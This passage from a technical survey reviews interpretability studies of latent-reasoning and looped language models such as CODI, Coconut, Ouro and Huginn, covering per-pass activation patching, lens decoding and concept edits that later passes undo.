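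The teacher's written steps also seem to shape what CODI's thoughts contain. When Liang and Pan removed the loss that matches the student's state to the teacher's at the answer position, the last intermediate value was still readable on their longest problems. It disappeared when they also removed the loss for writing out the steps. The trace therefore apparently came from learning to write the steps in the same network, not from matching the teacher's state.

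Larger models, by contrast, may depend less on their latent thoughts, since a stronger base model can answer more questions without any reasoning. That would explain why Li and colleagues saw fewer flips in larger models, and why Coconut's thoughts mattered less in Llama than in GPT-2. The largest models in any of these studies have 8 billion parameters, and none of the studies used more than six thoughts, except for Liang and Pan's trial with up to 20.

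Aswal and colleagues trained a different model for each task, so they cannot fully separate the effect of the task from that of the training. Training one model on both arithmetic and graph puzzles would help. If restoring all of that model's latent thoughts recovered the answer in arithmetic but not in the puzzles, the difference would have to come from the problems themselves.

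## Looped models, which reason without adding positions

A looped model reasons by passing the states at the existing token positions through the same layers several times before it produces a token. Unlike Coconut and CODI, which give each latent thought its own position, it adds no positions. A map by layer and token position therefore has only one cell for the several different states the model computes at that layer and position.

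Much of the research concerns two models, Ouro-2.6B and Huginn. Ouro-2.6B applies its whole stack of 48 layers four times. Huginn, with 3.5 billion parameters, has two opening layers, a repeated core of four layers, and two closing layers. With 16 passes through the core, its eight layers give an effective depth of 2 + 4 × 16 + 2 = 68 layers.

### Adding the pass to the site

A site in a looped model needs a third coordinate, the loop index $k$, which counts the passes. Write $h_i^{(l,k)}$ for the state at position $i$ after layer $l$ of pass $k$. In Ouro, leaving normalisation aside, each pass starts where the last one stopped:

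$$h_i^{(0,\,k+1)} = h_i^{(48,\,k)}$$

A 12-token prompt then has 12 × 48 × 4 = 2,304 sites instead of 576. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, warn that standard recording software keeps only the last pass, without raising an error. A researcher could publish a map of pass 4 believing it describes the layers in general. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Looped Diffusion Language Models*, repeat layers inside a masked diffusion model, where each site needs a fourth coordinate, the denoising step, in addition to the loop index.

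Suppose a model has to name the currency of the country shaped like a boot, and a researcher reads two words from the state at the final position after each pass. These are invented probabilities:

| Word | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Pass 3 | Pass 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Italy" | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.3 |
| "lira" | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

The position holds the intermediate result after pass 2 and the answer after pass 4, but the average makes it look as if the position holds a weak mixture of both words.

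*Beyond the Training Horizon* (Liang, Jin and Pan, 2026) studies a small looped model whose prompts give a starting entity and a list of relations to apply in turn. The model answers at a marker after the last relation, and the state at that marker moved one entity along the chain with each pass. On prompts of 15 tokens, longer than any in training, applying the output layer to that state gave the correct entity after every pass tested.

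Averaging over passes does less harm once the states stop changing. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney and Arroyo, 2026) reports that each layer in many looped models settles towards its own fixed state and returns to it in every pass. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues, 2026) counted a token as settled when its late changes were less than a quarter the size of its early ones. By that measure, 93 to 96 per cent of tokens settled in Ouro-2.6B, but only 10 to 19 per cent did in Ouro-1.4B. Nearly all tokens settled in Huginn, yet the model's top prediction still changed about 1.5 times per token across passes.

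### What a patch in one pass changes later

If we write out all the passes in order, a looped model is a deeper transformer with repeated weights. A patch in pass 2 affects the rest of that pass and all later passes, at the patched position and later positions, just as a patch in an ordinary layer affects the layers above.

Because a looped model reuses its weights, the layers that computed the original answer in pass 2 run again in pass 3, and they may recompute it from positions the patch did not touch. A researcher can patch layer 10 in one pass without patching it in the others, but a locate-then-edit method changes the layer's weights, which all the passes share.

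The effect also depends on how the prompt enters the loop. Olszowiec and colleagues distinguish models such as Ouro, which receive the prompt once, from models such as Huginn, which start from a random state and receive the prompt again in every pass. In a simple example of the second kind, the state is a single number that starts at zero, and each pass halves it and adds the input. The clean input is 4 and the corrupted input is 2.

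| Run | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Pass 3 | Pass 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4 | 6 | 7 | 7.5 |
| Corrupted | 2 | 3 | 3.5 | 3.75 |
| Corrupted, with the clean state restored after pass 2 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Share of the gap restored | 0% | 100% | 43% | 20% |

The patch fades because the model keeps receiving the corrupted input. Huginn seems to behave this way. Wang and Reid replaced the prompt encoding it receives, starting at a chosen pass, with the encoding of a prompt that differed by one word. The final answer switched to the new prompt's answer in all 30 tests, even when the replacement began after 12 of the 16 passes. The old answer faded within about two passes. Restoring a clean state early in Huginn would therefore probably have little effect on the final answer, even if that state was important when the model computed it.

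To corrupt a subject in Huginn, a researcher has to add noise to the encoding that every pass receives, because the model is trained to ignore its random starting state. Olszowiec and colleagues found that noise four times the size of the entry state reduced Ouro's output to broken or unrelated text, while noise fifty times as large left models like Huginn mostly unaffected. In Ouro the noise corrupted the prompt, whereas in Huginn it changed only the random starting state.

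### Reading states pass by pass

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, looked for reasoning steps in Huginn's core. They gave the model small arithmetic problems such as (9 + 8) × 2, made it answer immediately, and decoded the state at the final position after every layer of every pass. They used two decoders, the logit lens, which applies the output layer directly, and the coda lens, which first sends the state through Huginn's two final layers.

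The two decoders gave different results for the same states. After the fourth core layer, the logit lens gave words such as "friendships" and "impulse" where the coda lens gave digits. After the first core layer, the logit lens gave mostly digits and the coda lens gave words such as "answer" and "clarification". This pattern repeated in every pass, so with either decoder alone, the digits would seem to disappear and return. Lu and colleagues suggest that the fourth layer differs because its output has to suit both the next pass and the closing layers.

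Lu and colleagues then followed 67 sums that Huginn solved, using the better decoder for each layer. In 2 × 3 + 1, a model working step by step should favour 6 first and 7 later. Instead, the intermediate result and the final answer both rose in the first few passes, with the final answer ahead. For most questions, the order reversed around pass 6. Lu and colleagues see little evidence of step-by-step reasoning, though Huginn solved only 19 per cent of such sums. They ran no interventions and leave activation patching to future work.

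Wang and Reid read both models with the Jacobian lens, which translates a state into the words it tends to make the model produce. With a lens aimed at Ouro's final output, they found mostly punctuation in the first three passes. They then fitted a separate lens to the end of each pass. On the boot riddle, pass 1 showed words like "footwear", and pass 2 showed "Italy", which remained in the later passes. On an easier question, "Paris" ranked first by the end of pass 1, while the answer to 47 + 38 settled only in pass 4.

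Ouro is trained so that the state at the end of each pass predicts the next token directly. Wang and Reid found that their lens could not carry the concept "Italy" across the boundary between passes, and conclude that Ouro computes it again in each pass rather than keeping it in its state from pass 2 onwards. In Huginn, each lens could read only the one or two passes before its own target. With lenses at uneven distances, concepts seemed to build up over the passes, but this trend disappeared when there was a lens for every pass.

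The pass in which a fact becomes readable also depends on training. Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026), in *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?*, trained small eight-pass models on invented biographies. When a model had memorised facts about 20,000 people, the facts came close to their final readability after 3.9 passes on average. With 100,000 people, this took 6.7 passes. When the training loss covered every pass and each pass had its own readout, the facts were readable after the first pass in all eight configurations.

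### Edits that later passes undo

Wang and Reid also edited concepts in Ouro. For example, if the model answers "Paris" to a question about France's capital, replacing France with Canada inside the model should change the answer to "Ottawa". They replaced one concept with the other along the lens directions for the two words, in one pass or several, and counted how often the answer changed as intended.

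| Passes edited | All 192 trials | Countries (of 48) | Months (of 48) | Animals (of 48) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 and 4 | 38% | 33 | 16 | 24 |
| 2 only | 21% | 31 | 0 | 9 |
| 4 only | 25% | 30 | 12 | 6 |

Editing pass 3 alone succeeded in 29 per cent of trials. The remaining 48 trials concerned numbers, and none of them succeeded.

The edits in pass 2 and pass 4 failed for different reasons. After a failed edit in pass 2, the new answer had a median rank of 7 at the end of that pass. By pass 4 it had fallen to 44, and the original answer had returned to first place. In pass 4, the original answer was already first when the edit began, and the edit raised the new answer only to rank 11.

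For countries, editing pass 2 alone did almost as well as editing three passes, so Wang and Reid's conclusion that an edit has to cover all the remaining passes is too strong there. They point out that the directions for different countries are well separated, but those for animals are nearly as well separated, and editing a single pass did much worse for animals.

Later passes can also repair damage, but only when it is limited. Removing one concept's direction in pass 2 changed none of the 42 answers that Ouro had got right. Removing the ten directions that best described each state left only 6 of them correct.

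In Huginn, the edits used lenses for the last three groups of passes. Editing only the last group changed 25 of 192 answers, as many as editing all three, while editing only the second-to-last group changed 5. In both models, the edits applied to every token position at once, so they show which passes matter but not which positions.

### Patches at one position in one pass

Liang and colleagues patched single positions in models with only three layers. In the model that answers at the marker, pass 5 normally applies the sixth relation in the list. They copied the state at that relation's token from a later pass of the same run into pass 5. The model then skipped the sixth relation and applied the seventh in all 58 cases they could score. Both states came from the same prompt, position and layers, so only the pass can explain the difference.

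They also copied the marker's state from another prompt in the same pass. The model then applied the next relation in its own prompt to the other prompt's entity. It did this in 95.2 per cent of cases at the fourteenth relation, which was beyond the training range. The marker supplies the entity, and the relation tokens determine which relation the model applies to it.

That model receives its input again in every pass. A second model, which receives its input only once, spread the steps of the chain over the sequence, with each entity appearing at the token of the relation that produced it. An ordinary position map would separate those steps well. The two models also differ in training and normalisation, so the repeated input may not cause the difference.

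Even in the second model, a patch that puts the right entity at the right position can fail because the copied state comes from the wrong pass. Liang and colleagues copied an early entity's state to a later position and measured the probability the model then gave to the next entity. The probability was 0.650 with a newly computed state, but 0.038 with the state from the same place five passes later, although the output layer still read the correct entity from that state 96.9 per cent of the time. Adding one fixed vector to that state brought the probability back up to 0.698.

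Massoli and colleagues patched a larger model that makes six passes through four layers and answers ten-step questions using facts stored in its weights. They found the position that held the latest intermediate entity and replaced only the part of the state that identified that entity. The replacement came from a chain with a different start but the same remaining relations. Patches at the start of passes 2 to 5 produced the other chain's answer in 79 to 97 per cent of cases. Replacing a random part of the same size produced that answer at least 67 percentage points less often. When the other chain reached the same entity by a different route, the model kept its original answer more than 99.5 per cent of the time.

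Timing may explain why a patch in a single pass was enough here, whereas many single-pass edits in Ouro failed. After patches in the first four passes, the new answer hardly ever appeared before pass 5, so the chain was still unfinished at the time of the patch. Ouro, by contrast, usually ranked its original answer first or near first by the end of pass 1.

Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, patched Ouro itself, after light fine-tuning on stories in which people pass a letter along. They chose sixteen attention heads in pass 4 and copied their activations between two stories. In the first story C hands the letter to D, and in the second C hands it to E. When they copied only the heads' attention patterns from the first story into the second, the model answered "E" in 71.1 per cent of cases, because it looked up C's handover but read the recipient from the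 second story. When they copied the heads' full output, it answered "D" in 93.8 per cent.

The fine-tuned model could not follow eight handovers, scoring 0 out of 256. Wu and colleagues raised the score to 251 by training a small extra layer to adjust the states between passes. Copying only the sixteen heads' attention patterns from the adjusted run into the unadjusted one raised the score to 248, while copying patterns from the wrong pass left it at 0.

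However, a pass does not always correspond to one step of the task. Wu and colleagues trained a smaller model to walk along graphs, and its predicted node advanced mainly one step per pass on some inputs and mainly two on others.

None of these studies repeats the original causal tracing experiment. Massoli and colleagues come closest, but their entities are single invented tokens, so they have no separate last subject token. It is still untested whether Ouro or Huginn has the early site. One could run causal tracing on Ouro with the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" and restore each state twice, first in one pass only and then in that pass and all later ones. The difference between the two scores would show how much of the patch the later passes had undone.
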